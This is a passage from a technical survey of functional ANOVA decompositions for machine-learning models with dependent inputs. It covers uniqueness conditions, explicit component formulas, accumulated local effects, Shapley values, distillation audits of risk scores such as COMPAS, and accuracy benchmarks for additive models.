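The analysts were surprised that the interaction was negative for the longest questionnaires, and concluded that respondents lose patience and answer carelessly. That may be true, but in a pure interaction with four cells, every row and column averages zero, so the signs must alternate. If the cell for long questionnaires is negative, the cell for short ones must be too. The table shows only that having many questions of both types takes less time than the sum of the two main effects. Long questionnaires may still take longer overall once the main effects are included.

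## Uniqueness and explicit formulas for dependent inputs, 1994 to 2026

Purification gives one set of plots only if a single set of components satisfies Hooker's conditions. Whether there is only one such set depends on how the inputs vary together, not on the model. Since 1994, statisticians have found several conditions on the inputs that guarantee a single set, and in 2026 a group in France published formulas for its components. Critics still dispute whether these components are the right ones to plot.

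### Inputs that determine one another

Uniqueness fails when one input is an exact function of others. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let x₃ always equal x₁x₂. Any two of the three inputs are independent, so a table of correlations doesn't reveal the dependence. The function x₁x₂ can be written as either a pure interaction between x₁ and x₂ or a main effect of x₃, and both versions satisfy hierarchical orthogonality. In the similar example from the section on Hooker, x₃ equalled the product in only 95 percent of cases, and the other 5 percent were enough to tell the two versions apart.

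Exact relations like this occur in real data. In the Münster study's intensive-care data, the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale was the sum of the scores for its parts. Adding a straight line to the curve for the total and subtracting the same line from the curve for each part therefore changes all these plots without changing the predictions. Purification cannot choose between these versions, because it only moves effects out of interactions and these are all main effects.

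### Conditions on the density

Charles Stone's 1994 result covers inputs that each lie in a bounded range. The components are unique if the joint density stays between two positive limits everywhere in the box that these ranges form, which means that no combination of values can be impossible or arbitrarily rare. Jianhua Huang stated hierarchical orthogonality explicitly in 1998, under a similar assumption.

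In 2012, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur relaxed the assumption in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*. Their condition compares each combination of values with how common it would be if the inputs were independent. For every way of splitting the inputs into two groups, u and the rest,

p(x) ≥ M · pᵤ(xᵤ) · p₋ᵤ(x₋ᵤ)

where M is a fixed positive number. In the AND example from the previous section, each combination with unequal inputs has a probability of 0.1. Independent inputs would give 0.25, so the condition holds with M = 0.4.

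The proof of uniqueness rests on an inequality. If the functions hᵤ satisfy hierarchical orthogonality and there are k of them, then

E[(Σ hᵤ)²] ≥ δ^(k−1) Σ E[hᵤ²], with δ = 1 − √(1 − M)

If a model had two decompositions, subtracting one from the other would give a set of functions that add up to zero. The left side would then be zero, so every function on the right would also have to be zero, and the two decompositions would be the same.

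The inequality also limits how far large components can cancel one another, but the bound is very loose. In the AND example, δ is 0.23 and k is 4, so the mean square of the sum must be at least 1.1 percent of the sum of the components' mean squares. The true minimum is 40 percent. Because k counts components of every order, the bound is almost useless with ten inputs.

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur also proposed a way to divide the variance when components are correlated. Each component's share is its own variance plus its covariance with every component whose set of inputs neither contains its own set nor is contained in it. For the product of two normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 32 percent to each main effect and 36 percent to the interaction. The shares always add up to 100 percent, but they can be negative, and a negative share is hard to read as a measure of importance.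 For example, if F = 2x₁ − x₂ and the inputs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, x₁ gets 157 percent and x₂ gets −57 percent.

### Correlated normal inputs

Neither condition covers that product of normal inputs. With a correlation of 0.5, the density at (3, −3) is 0.00014 times its value under independence, and the ratio falls towards zero further out, so no fixed M works.

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, replaced the density condition with two others. The first is that any quantity that can be computed from each of two groups of inputs on its own must also be computable from the inputs the groups share. This rules out an input that is a function of others, and some less obvious cases. For example, suppose that x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign but are otherwise unrelated. Neither determines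 the other, but each determines the sign, so an effect of the sign could be included in the curve for x₁ or the curve for x₂.

The second condition limits how strongly groups of inputs may depend on one another. For each pair of groups, Il Idrissi and colleagues take the highest correlation that any function of one group can have with any function of the other, after setting aside what the groups share. They put the negatives of these correlations in a matrix with one row and one column per group and ones on the diagonal. The matrix must be positive definite, which means that if its rows and columns are weighted by the same numbers, not all zero, the entries sum to a positive value. With two inputs, this only requires the highest correlation to be below 1. For normal inputs, the highest correlation is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, so the theorem covers the product at any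 correlation strictly between −1 and 1.

Il Idrissi and colleagues call their conditions very mild, but the second becomes stricter as the number of inputs grows. Three yes/no inputs with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair violate it, because 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 is negative. The 2012 theorem still guarantees unique components for these inputs if all eight combinations occur. Each theorem therefore covers cases that the other leaves out, and inputs that meet neither theorem's conditions may still have unique components.

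The 2023 paper also explains why simple averaging fails when inputs are correlated. Averaging F over the cases with a given x₁ is an orthogonal projection. It finds the function of x₁ closest to F, which includes part of the effect of x₂. The components are oblique projections, like coordinates on axes that do not meet at right angles. But analysts still had to solve Hooker's constrained least-squares problem to compute the components for a real model.

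### Sign divided by probability

For categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues found an exact solution in 2026. With two yes/no inputs, it reduces to

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = c · s(x₁, x₂) / p(x₁, x₂)

where p is the probability of the combination, and the sign s is +1 if the inputs are equal and −1 if they differ. At any given value of x₁, there is one cell with each sign. Weighting each cell by its probability cancels the division and leaves 1 − 1 = 0, as hierarchical orthogonality requires.

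The difference F(0, 0) − F(0, 1) − F(1, 0) + F(1, 1) is zero for any additive function, so any nonzero value must come entirely from the interaction. The constant c is therefore this difference divided by the sum of 1/p over the four cells. For AND, c is 1/25, or 0.04.

| | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sign | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
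| Sign divided by probability | 2.5 | −10 | −10 | 2.5 |
| Multiplied by 0.04 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The last row matches the result of purification. The formula also reproduces the four interactions in the blood-pressure table from the section on Hooker. It needs no repeated passes, however strongly the inputs are correlated. Purification needed 57 passes for probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01, but the formula gives 0.01 and −0.49 directly.

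Because of the division by p, a heat map of a pure interaction between two yes/no inputs always shows the rarest combination in the strongest colour. This rule is not exact for larger tables, but a few cells with little data can still dominate the heat map.

For inputs with more categories, Ferrere and colleagues choose one category of each input as a reference and build a similar function for every combination of the other categories. For two inputs with three and four categories, this gives one constant, five functions for the main effects (two for the first input and three for the second), and six for the interaction. The total is twelve, the number of cells in the table. If every cell has a positive probability, a system of linear equations gives one coefficient for each function, and the components are unique.

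The equations are practical for up to about 10,000 combinations of input values. Computing the components and the Shapley values took 0.5 seconds for a table of cars with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for a table of nursery-school applications with 12,960. Most real tables have far more possible combinations than rows. For those tables, the method uses only the combinations that occur and adds functions one at a time, starting with main effects, until the functions can reproduce any prediction on those rows.

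This order of selection settles ambiguous cases by convention. In one test, x₃ was an exact copy of x₂, and the model was the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. The method chose no function of x₃, because x₂ came first and already contained the same information. The result therefore shows no effect of x₃, although the model uses it. If the two columns had been swapped, x₂ would have been left out instead. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary, and that any additive model of sparse categorical data has the same problem.

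### Legendre polynomials divided by the density

Later in 2026, Ferrere and colleagues extended the idea to continuous inputs. In place of signs they use Legendre polynomials, a standard sequence that begins with 1, x and (3x² − 1)/2. Over the interval from −1 to 1, every polynomial after the first averages zero. For a set u of inputs, the building blocks of the component fᵤ are, up to a constant factor,

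ξ(xᵤ) = Π φₘ(xⱼ) / pᵤ(xᵤ)

Here the product runs over the inputs j in u, each φₘ is a Legendre polynomial of degree 1 or higher, which may differ from input to input, and pᵤ is the joint density of the inputs in u alone. For a pair, the average of such a function at a given x₁ is

E[ξ | x₁] = ∫ [φₘ(x₁) φₙ(x₂) / p₁₂(x₁, x₂)] · [p₁₂(x₁, x₂) / p₁(x₁)] dx₂

= [φₘ(x₁) / p₁(x₁)] ∫ φₙ(x₂) dx₂ = 0

The density p₁₂ cancels, and the remaining integral is zero. The same holds with the two inputs exchanged, so any sum of these functions is a pure interaction.

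The product of two dependent inputs does not generally average zero when one input is held fixed. Suppose two inputs have the density (1 + θx₁x₂)/4 on the square from −1 to 1, which gives them a correlation of θ/3. The product x₁x₂ then averages θx₁²/3 at a given x₁, so it contains a main effect. Dividing the product by the density makes its average zero at every x₁.

Ferrere and colleagues prove that these functions form a Riesz basis, so every function with finite variance has exactly one set of coefficients, and a small change in the function can change the coefficients only by a limited amount. The proof assumes Stone's condition that the density stays between two positive constants. Rescaling each input to lie between −1 and 1 does not alter the components, but normal inputs still fail the condition because their rescaled density falls to zero at the edges.

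### Estimating the density

In practice, nobody knows the density. Ferrere and colleagues propose a simple estimator that needs only the rows of a table and the model's predictions for them:

1. Rescale each input to lie between −1 and 1.
2. Estimate the density of each input and each pair as a sum of Legendre polynomials. The coefficients are averages over the rows. Estimates below a small threshold, usually 0.01, are raised to it so that the division does not produce enormous values.
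3. Compute the building blocks for every row.
4. Select the useful ones and fit their coefficients to the predictions by least squares.

With eight inputs, polynomials up to degree 10 and all pairs of inputs, there are 2,881 building blocks. For boosted trees trained on California house prices, the calculation took about 11 seconds on a laptop. For a neural network trained on the same data, calculating the main effects alone took 0.13 seconds.

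An estimated density does not cancel the true one exactly, so the estimated interactions are not quite pure. Across six data sets, among interactions with at least 1 percent of the variance, the highest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects was just under 0.1. That is small enough for most plots, but the correlation only tests whether the components satisfy the conditions, which incorrect components could also do.

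No theory yet describes how fast the estimates approach the true components as the number of rows grows. The standard results need adapting even when the density is known, because the building blocks are correlated. If the density is unknown, the rate will depend on how smooth both the density and the model are. Ferrere and colleagues leave both problems open and call this the main limitation of their work. A user therefore cannot tell from the number of rows how far a curve may be from the true component, and has no confidence intervals like those Fang and colleagues derived for boosted additive models.

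### TreeHFD

In a tree ensemble, the components can be tables with a limited number of cells, because each tree predicts the same value throughout a leaf. Bénard's 2025 algorithm, TreeHFD, estimates these tables for a trained ensemble from a sample of rows, whereas the purification algorithm needs the density as an input. In experiments by Ferrere and colleagues with US census data, TreeHFD and their own estimator gave similar age curves for the same boosted trees, especially at ages with many people.

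According to Ferrere and colleagues, TreeHFD requires too much computation for deep trees and assumes that no leaf is empty. This assumption prevents its direct use on sparse categorical tables, such as one of positions in the game Connect Four, which has 42 inputs with three categories each but only 67,000 distinct rows. For an ensemble of shallow trees on numerical data, however, TreeHFD avoids the least certain step of the general method.

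### Accumulated local effects

Apley objects to the whole approach, arguing that any decomposition with uncorrelated main effects must misrepresent even F(x) = x₁ + x₂ when the inputs are correlated. The terms x₁ and x₂ are then correlated, so the decomposition has to replace them with other functions.

The argument is correct for such decompositions, but Hooker's allows correlated main effects, so it returns x₁ and x₂ up to constants. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, nevertheless repeat the objection against the generalised functional ANOVA. They list six requirements for a decomposition, including that a function of some inputs needs only components of those inputs, and that decomposing a component again returns it unchanged. They show that Apley's method meets all six, but Hooker's decomposition also meets them whenever its components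 are unique. For instance, it then gives no interaction between x₁ and x₂ for a sum of functions that each leave out x₁ or x₂.

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. For a smooth function, the main effect of x₁ is

ALE₁(x) = ∫ E[∂F/∂x₁ | x₁ = z] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the lowest value of x₁ up to x. To estimate it, one divides the range of x₁ into intervals. For each row, one computes the prediction at both ends of its interval, with the other inputs unchanged, and takes the difference. Averaging the differences within each interval and adding them up from left to right gives the curve. A patient who is 171 centimetres tall might count as 170 and then as 172, but never as 150 with the same weight, so the model hardly has to extrapolate. For x₁ + x₂, the second term cancels in every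 difference and the curve is a straight line with slope 1.

ALE needs no density estimate and is fast. A main effect takes two predictions per row, however fine the intervals, and an interaction takes four. On US census data for 30,162 people, an interaction plot took about 15 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for partial dependence on a coarser grid. In simulations with two nearly equal inputs and the true function x₁ + x₂², ALE curves for neural networks stayed close to the true linear and quadratic effects in all 50 repetitions, while many partial dependence curves were far off. These experiments do not compare ALE with functional ANOVA.

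Products are harder for both methods. For F(x) = x₁x₂ with standard normal inputs and correlation ρ, the rate of change with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages ρz among cases with x₁ = z. Integrating this average gives a main effect of (ρ/2)(x₁² − 1). Apley's 2016 paper prints twice this value, apparently because it omits the factor of 1/2 from the integral. The table compares the coefficient of x² − 1 in the three methods.

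| Correlation ρ | Partial dependence | ALE | Weighted functional ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The objection that main effects mix the model with the correlations in the data applies here to both Hooker's method and ALE, though ALE's curves are smaller. At a correlation of 0.5, the ALE main effects leave 45 percent of the variance unexplained, and Hooker's weighted main effects leave 36 percent. The weighted curves are the better additive summary of the predictions, while ALE better shows how predictions respond to small changes in realistic cases.

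Functional ANOVA can also give a flat line for the product if its weights are the product of the inputs' separate densities. Apley mentions this option, which Charles Roosen discussed in a 1995 thesis, but notes that it brings back the extrapolation Hooker wanted to avoid.

### Comparing two populations

Weights that follow the data cause another problem when an analyst compares two groups. Suppose that patients stay longer in hospital K than in hospital H. Either K's patients are sicker, or K treats similar patients differently. Economists separate these explanations with the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which fits a linear model in each population. It then splits the gap into a part due to differences in the average inputs and a part due to differences in the coefficients.

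Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, replace the linear models with flexible ones and compare their components. They find that this comparison can show differences in treatment where there are none. Suppose that in both hospitals the stay in days is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is a severity score and x₂ is another input, independent of x₁. Both inputs average 0 in hospital H, but severity averages 3 in hospital K. The main effect of severity is x₁ in H and x₁ − 3 in K, because it must average zero over each hospital's own patients. On H's patients, K's main effect is therefore 3 days lower on average than H's. An analyst would conclude that K's treatment of severe cases shortens stays by 3 days, although the hospitals treat patients identically.

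The constant is 3 days higher in K, so the errors cancel in the total. The analyst would still correctly attribute the whole gap to the patients, and only the breakdown by input would be wrong. But that breakdown is usually the reason for using such a method, since it is supposed to show a hospital what to change.

The inputs in this example are independent, so correlation does not cause the error. Quintero and colleagues prove that for additive functions of independent inputs, the error disappears only if each term has the same average in both populations. For any two different populations, functional ANOVA makes the error on at least one function. ALE can make it too, for instance with a product. For discrete inputs, and under smoothness assumptions, they show that only a decomposition that ignores the input distribution always avoids the error. They expect the same for continuous inputs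 but have not proved it.

An analyst could use one set of weights for both hospitals, such as the distribution of their pooled patients. Identical models would then have identical components. But the model for hospital H would have to make predictions for kinds of patients that only hospital K treats, and those predictions could be close to arbitrary.

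## Explaining a finished model with the same components, 2014 to 2026

Analysts often have to explain a model they did not choose, such as a commercial risk score. They can divide the model's components among its inputs to get Shapley values, which explain one prediction at a time, or fit an additive model to its outputs to get curves and surfaces that approximate all its predictions. Researchers disagree about whether such explanations are good enough for important decisions.

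### Dividing the components equally

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, which some of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study used, applies this rule to predictions, as Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) explain in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected prediction when that input is revealed, taken over all the orders in which a case's inputs can be revealed one at a time.

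Take the product x₁x₂ of two independent uniform inputs at the point (1, 1). Before either input is known, the expected prediction is 0.25. Revealing x₁ raises it to 0.5, and revealing x₂ then raises it to 1. So x₁ adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. By symmetry, x₂ has the same value.

The components give this result without going through the orders:

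φⱼ(x) = Σ fᵤ(xᵤ) / |u|

where the sum runs over all sets u that contain input j. At (1, 1), each main effect is 0.25 and the interaction is 0.25, so each input receives 0.25 + 0.25/2 = 0.375. The two values add up to 0.75, the difference between the prediction and the constant.

Owen (2014) derived the formula for shares of variance. Gevaert and Saeys (2022) show in *PDD-SHAP* that his proof also works for the components themselves. The proof treats each component as a separate game. The interaction between x₁ and x₂ contributes only when both inputs are known, so each gets half the credit and the other inputs get none. Shapley's rule also requires values to add across games, so an input's Shapley value is the sum of its shares from all the components.

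Calculating exact Shapley values for a model with d inputs can require an average for each of the 2ᵈ sets of known inputs, but low-order models need far fewer. For six inputs, Herren and colleagues show that SHAP's sampling scheme needs only 12 of the 62 intermediate sets if the model has no interactions above pairs. Gevaert and Saeys train small trees to reproduce the low-order components and use them to compute Shapley values. For a model of California house prices, training the trees and explaining 1,000 predictions took less than 2 seconds, while three standard methods each took at least 68 seconds. With components up to pairs, the results matched those of a standard method with an R² near 0.9 or higher on most of the five data sets.

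### What a single number hides

The additive function 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.5 has the same average as the product x₁x₂ and the same Shapley values at (1, 1). If x₁ stays at 1, the two functions differ for any x₂ other than 1.

| | Product x₁x₂ | Additive function |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ at (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Prediction at (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of x₁ at (1, 0) | 0.125 | 0.375 |

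A Shapley value can also be zero for an input that matters. Let F(x) = x₁ − 2x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1), the main effect of x₁ is 1 and the interaction is −2. The Shapley value of x₁ is its main effect plus half the interaction, 1 − 2/2 = 0. But changing x₁ to −1 would change the prediction from −1 to 1.

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out that nobody can tell from the Shapley values of one case whether they come from main effects or from complicated interactions. Plotting the values for many cases gives a clue, because in an additive model the Shapley values of an input lie on a single curve. For the product x₁x₂, by contrast, the Shapley value of x₁ ranges from 0.125 to 0.375 among cases with x₁ = 1, depending on x₂.

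Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which show more of the model by assigning a separate amount to each group of up to n inputs. They are ordinary Shapley values when n = 1 and a full decomposition when n equals the number of inputs. Estimating them becomes difficult for large groups. In a test with a chessboard pattern in three inputs, the estimates were precise if the sample was large enough. With a pattern in seven inputs, even a million samples were enough only to detect a high-order interaction, not to measure its exact size. Small samples produced false low-order effects.

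### How to fill in the unknown inputs

SHAP requires an expected prediction when only some of the inputs are known, and that prediction depends on what one assumes about the others. Herren and colleagues compared several assumptions for F(x) = −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1).

| Distribution of the unknown inputs | Shapley value of x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, mean 0 | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
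| Mean 0, correlations of 0.5 to 0.9 | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Independent, centred on the case itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, x₂ gets a Shapley value near zero although it raises the prediction by 1.5. Its correlation with x₁ is 0.9, so a high x₂ suggests a high x₁, which lowers the expected prediction. Herren and colleagues conclude that the link to functional ANOVA cannot determine which Shapley values to use, because the distribution is part of what those values measure.

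Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every rule for filling in the unknown inputs corresponds to exactly one decomposition of the model, as long as the result depends only on the known inputs. They also prove that when the unknown inputs are drawn independently of the known ones, as in partial dependence, the Shapley values of a GAM are its curves, up to constants, even if the inputs are correlated. When they computed SHAP values for a GAM from InterpretML, the values for the input they plotted lay almost exactly on its curve.

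When inputs are correlated, averaging over cases with the same known values can distort the Shapley values of even a simple additive model. Let F(x) = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have a standard normal distribution and their correlation is 0.5. At (2, 0), partial dependence averaging gives Shapley values of 2 and 0, which match the two terms of F. Averaging over cases with the same known values gives 2.5 and −0.5.

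Enouen and Liu (2025) prefer this second kind of average in *INSTASHAP* because it avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs. They train an additive model that produces such Shapley values directly. During training, the program hides a random set of inputs, and the terms whose inputs are all visible must add up to the expected prediction. Since the same terms have to work for every set, this also determines which effects belong in the curves and which in the surfaces. Dividing each finished term equally among its inputs then gives the Shapley values.

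Enouen and Liu also suggest testing whether SHAP suits a data set by training a GAM and checking whether it matches the black box.

| Task | Black box (neural network) | GAM | Additive model with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, squared error as a share of variance | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Type of tree cover, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| 200 species of birds in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

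For the photographs, the GAM adds up separate scores for small patches, and the model with interactions uses blocks of nine patches. In all three tasks, the GAM does much worse than the neural network, so Shapley values without interactions probably hide a large part of how the network works.

A GAM that passes the test is weaker evidence. The function x₁ + x₂ is itself a GAM, but the Shapley values that Enouen and Liu recommend give x₂ a value of −0.5 where it contributes nothing. This is consistent with their theorems, which show that a GAM with correlated inputs can represent functions that SHAP cannot describe without interactions.

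### Training an additive model on a risk score

Distillation trains a simple model to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues used it to audit risk scores whose formulas they could not inspect. They also could not obtain scores for new cases, so they used existing records containing both scores and actual outcomes. For each score, they trained one additive model to predict the score and another to predict the outcome from the same inputs. Subtracting the second model's curves from the first's shows where the score assigns more or less risk than the outcomes justify.

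They first tested the method where they could check the answer. For a published formula that predicts whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, the additive model recovered the three correct weights (3, 1 and 1) and gave the other inputs zero weight. For a Chicago police score, they included eight inputs that the police said the score used and eight that the police said it did not, including race and sex. The model showed effects for the first eight and none for the others.

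Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS. Earlier offences had a similar effect on the score and on the recorded outcomes. But judged against those outcomes, the score was too high for African Americans and women, and too low for white defendants and people aged 18 and 19. They caution that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

The more closely the additive model reproduces the score, the more readers can trust these curves. The table shows the root mean squared error.

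| Risk score | Scale | Linear model | GAM | GA2M | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |

For the Chicago score, the random forest did clearly better than the GA2M, so the score probably contains higher-order interactions. For COMPAS, the GA2M's error of 2 points on a ten-point scale is large, but the forest did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data lowered the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. The most likely explanation is that COMPAS uses information missing from the records.

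Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs. If the black box uses a helpful input that the auditor lacks, both additive models should make large errors on the same cases. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores. The COMPAS correlation weakens the finding on race, because the curve for race may include effects of missing inputs that are correlated with race.

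### Different additive summaries of one model

Distillation, Shapley values and partial dependence can each give one curve per input, but the curves agree only if the model is additive. In the earlier example x₁x₂, now with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.5, the partial dependence curve is at 0 when x₁ = 2. At the same point, the average Shapley value is 0.75 if unknown inputs are filled in as in partial dependence, and the curve of a distilled GAM is at 1.2. Tan and co-authors returned to the choice among these methods in a 2023 article, *Considerations when learning additive explanations for black-box models*.

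The distilled curve is higher because a GAM without interactions is fitted to reproduce as much of the product as possible with its curves. Including interactions in the distilled model reduces this effect, but someone has to choose which ones. *META-ANOVA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) chooses them by querying the black box. The method measures how fast the prediction changes with an input, and whether this rate depends on the other inputs. If it doesn't, the input has no interactions, and the method discards every larger set that contains it. It then repeats the test for pairs and larger groups. The method resembles Hooker's 2004 search, and both have the weakness of combining input values that may never occur together.

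The program then trains small neural networks for the remaining terms. Choi and colleagues tried limits of two, three and four inputs per interaction and reported the best result.

| Data set | Measure | Black box | Additive model | Highest order allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | Mean squared error | 0.164 | 0.165 | 4 |
| Abalone (age of shellfish) | Mean squared error | 0.432 | 0.427 | 4 |
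| German credit | AUC | 0.787 | 0.778 | 2 |
| Online news | AUC | 0.723 | 0.720 | 4 |
| Letter | AUC | 0.996 | 0.994 | 4 |

The additive models are nearly as accurate as the black boxes. But four of the five can contain terms with three or four inputs, which a reader cannot inspect in a single heat map, so these results do not show that terms with one or two inputs are enough for this accuracy.

On the house prices, the same three inputs were most important in SHAP and the additive model, but their relative importance differed. As a fraction of the top input's score, median income scored 0.76 in SHAP and 0.38 in the additive model, while the average number of rooms scored 0.21 in SHAP and 0.009 in the additive model. Part of this difference may come from how each method defines importance.

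Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, approximate a neural network's predictions using only main effects and pairs. They divide each input into a few bins and use least squares to find the tables of numbers that best reproduce the predictions. On three regression tasks, their method ranked the strongest pairs more accurately than five methods based on Shapley values. However, they defined the correct ranking by functional ANOVA, which gives their method an advantage. In a test on aircraft noise, a simpler version that averaged the predictions separately for each pair scored 0.99 for its ranking, compared with 0.91 for the full method (a perfect ranking scores 1). Increasing the number of bins from five to nine lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.85, because many cells then contained too few cases.

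### Measuring the unexplained share

An analyst can measure how much of a black box a low-order model misses by comparing the two models' predictions. The R package described in *midr* (2025) uses a method by Iwasawa and Matsumori that chooses the low-order terms to minimise the "uninterpreted variation ratio", the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that these terms do not explain.

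Schmid, Köhler and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, split the variance of a black box's predictions by order. They train a neural additive model with interactions on those predictions. Then, starting with the highest order, they move into the lower-order terms everything those terms can reproduce. This makes the sum of all the pairwise terms uncorrelated with the sum of all the main effects, which they call stacked orthogonality. The shares of variance for each order therefore add up to the total. Schmid and colleagues call the combined share of main effects and pairs the model's degree of interpretability.

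They applied the method to a random forest that predicts the biological condition of streams around Chesapeake Bay on a scale from 0 to 100. The main effects alone accounted for 90.8 percent of the variance in the forest's predictions, so their sum typically differs from the forest's prediction by about 0.3 standard deviations (the square root of 0.092). These figures measure how closely the main effects match the forest, not how accurately it predicts the condition of real streams.

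Stacked orthogonality can give different plots from Hooker's condition. In the earlier example where F(x) = x₁x₂ and x₃ equals the product in 95 percent of cases, Hooker's decomposition has no main effects, while the method of Schmid and colleagues would give x₃ a main effect of 0.9x₃. The main effects then approximate the model better, but the pairwise terms must subtract 0.9x₃, so at least one heat map contains an effect of x₃ alone and is no longer pure.

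### Explaining a black box or replacing it

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to use readable models instead of explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. She argued that an approximate explanation differs from the model in some cases and can mislead the people who rely on it. The plots of a readable model show it exactly. Enouen and Liu agree that readable models are preferable when accuracy is equal. On the bicycle data, their additive model with interactions had a slightly lower error than the neural network, and its heat map of hour and working day showed a pattern that SHAP mixed with other effects.

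Auditors often cannot replace the model they are examining. For example, a defendant with a COMPAS score, or a journalist investigating it, cannot make a court use another model. Tan and colleagues showed that auditors can use an additive model to learn useful facts about such a score without its owner's cooperation. An auditor who can query the black box can also compare the two models' predictions for each person and disregard the explanation where they differ.

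An explanation can leave little variance unexplained and still be wrong. Suppose x₃ equals x₁x₂ in 99.5 percent of cases. A GAM distilled from the function x₁x₂ would consist almost entirely of the term 0.99x₃ and explain 98 percent of the variance. A reader would conclude that the black box depends on x₃, which it never uses. Changing x₃ alone and querying the black box again would expose the mistake, but auditors who have only existing records cannot do this. In the Chicago test, the additive model correctly ignored eight unused inputs, which is encouraging, but the test covers only one score.

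The mistake disappears if the additive model makes the decisions, because its predictions do depend on x₃. Distillation can therefore also help replace a black box, as when TabDistill passes the interactions it selects to an EBM. Choi and colleagues similarly suggest training a black box first and then using the additive model distilled from it, though they say the advantages over fitting an additive model directly are not yet clear. For developers who can choose their model, whether to explain a black box or replace it depends mainly on how much accuracy they would lose by replacing it.

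## What is lost by stopping at pairs: accuracy from 2021 to 2026

In 2013, GA2Ms were nearly as accurate as random forests on ten data sets. In later studies, which cover hundreds of data sets and include stronger competitors, EBMs are often about as accurate as boosted trees when the table is small or the output is yes/no. EBMs fall further behind boosted trees on larger tables with numerical outputs, and the newest tabular foundation models are more accurate than either.

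### Benchmarks

Researchers disagree about whether readable models have to be less accurate. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), Kruschel and colleagues found strong evidence against such a trade-off in a comparison that focused on GAMs. Billa and colleagues thought that this study used too few data sets and too few kinds of model. They tested nine methods for regression and seven for classification, with EBMs in both groups, on 216 real data sets from the public PMLB collection.

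On the 137 regression data sets, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best. The ranking of the methods was fairly stable, and simple properties of a data set helped to predict it. On the 79 classification data sets, no method was consistently ahead, and the same properties did little to help choose one. The study did not include black boxes such as XGBoost, so it shows how EBMs compare with other readable models but not what they lose by stopping at pairs.

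*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that does include black boxes and adds new models as they appear. It has 51 data sets and scores models with Elo ratings, as in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a model rated 400 points above another should have the lower error in about 91 percent of comparisons. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. The table shows some of the scores that *TabAbax* (2026) lists for November 2026. Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model, ran with its default settings. The other models' scores are for versions that combine several fits with tuned settings.

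| Model | All 51 data sets | 13 regression data sets | 38 classification data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,444 | 1,365 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,150 | 1,302 |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,183 | 1,185 |
| Linear model | 988 | 435 | 1,070 |

The EBM ranks 58th of 99 entries, many of which are versions of the same model. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to inspect than a combination, has 1,220 points. The scores imply that the EBM has a lower error than XGBoost in about 41 percent of classification comparisons but only about 16 percent of regression comparisons. The regression scores are less certain because they come from 13 data sets, and the 95 percent interval for the EBM extends 190 points below its score.

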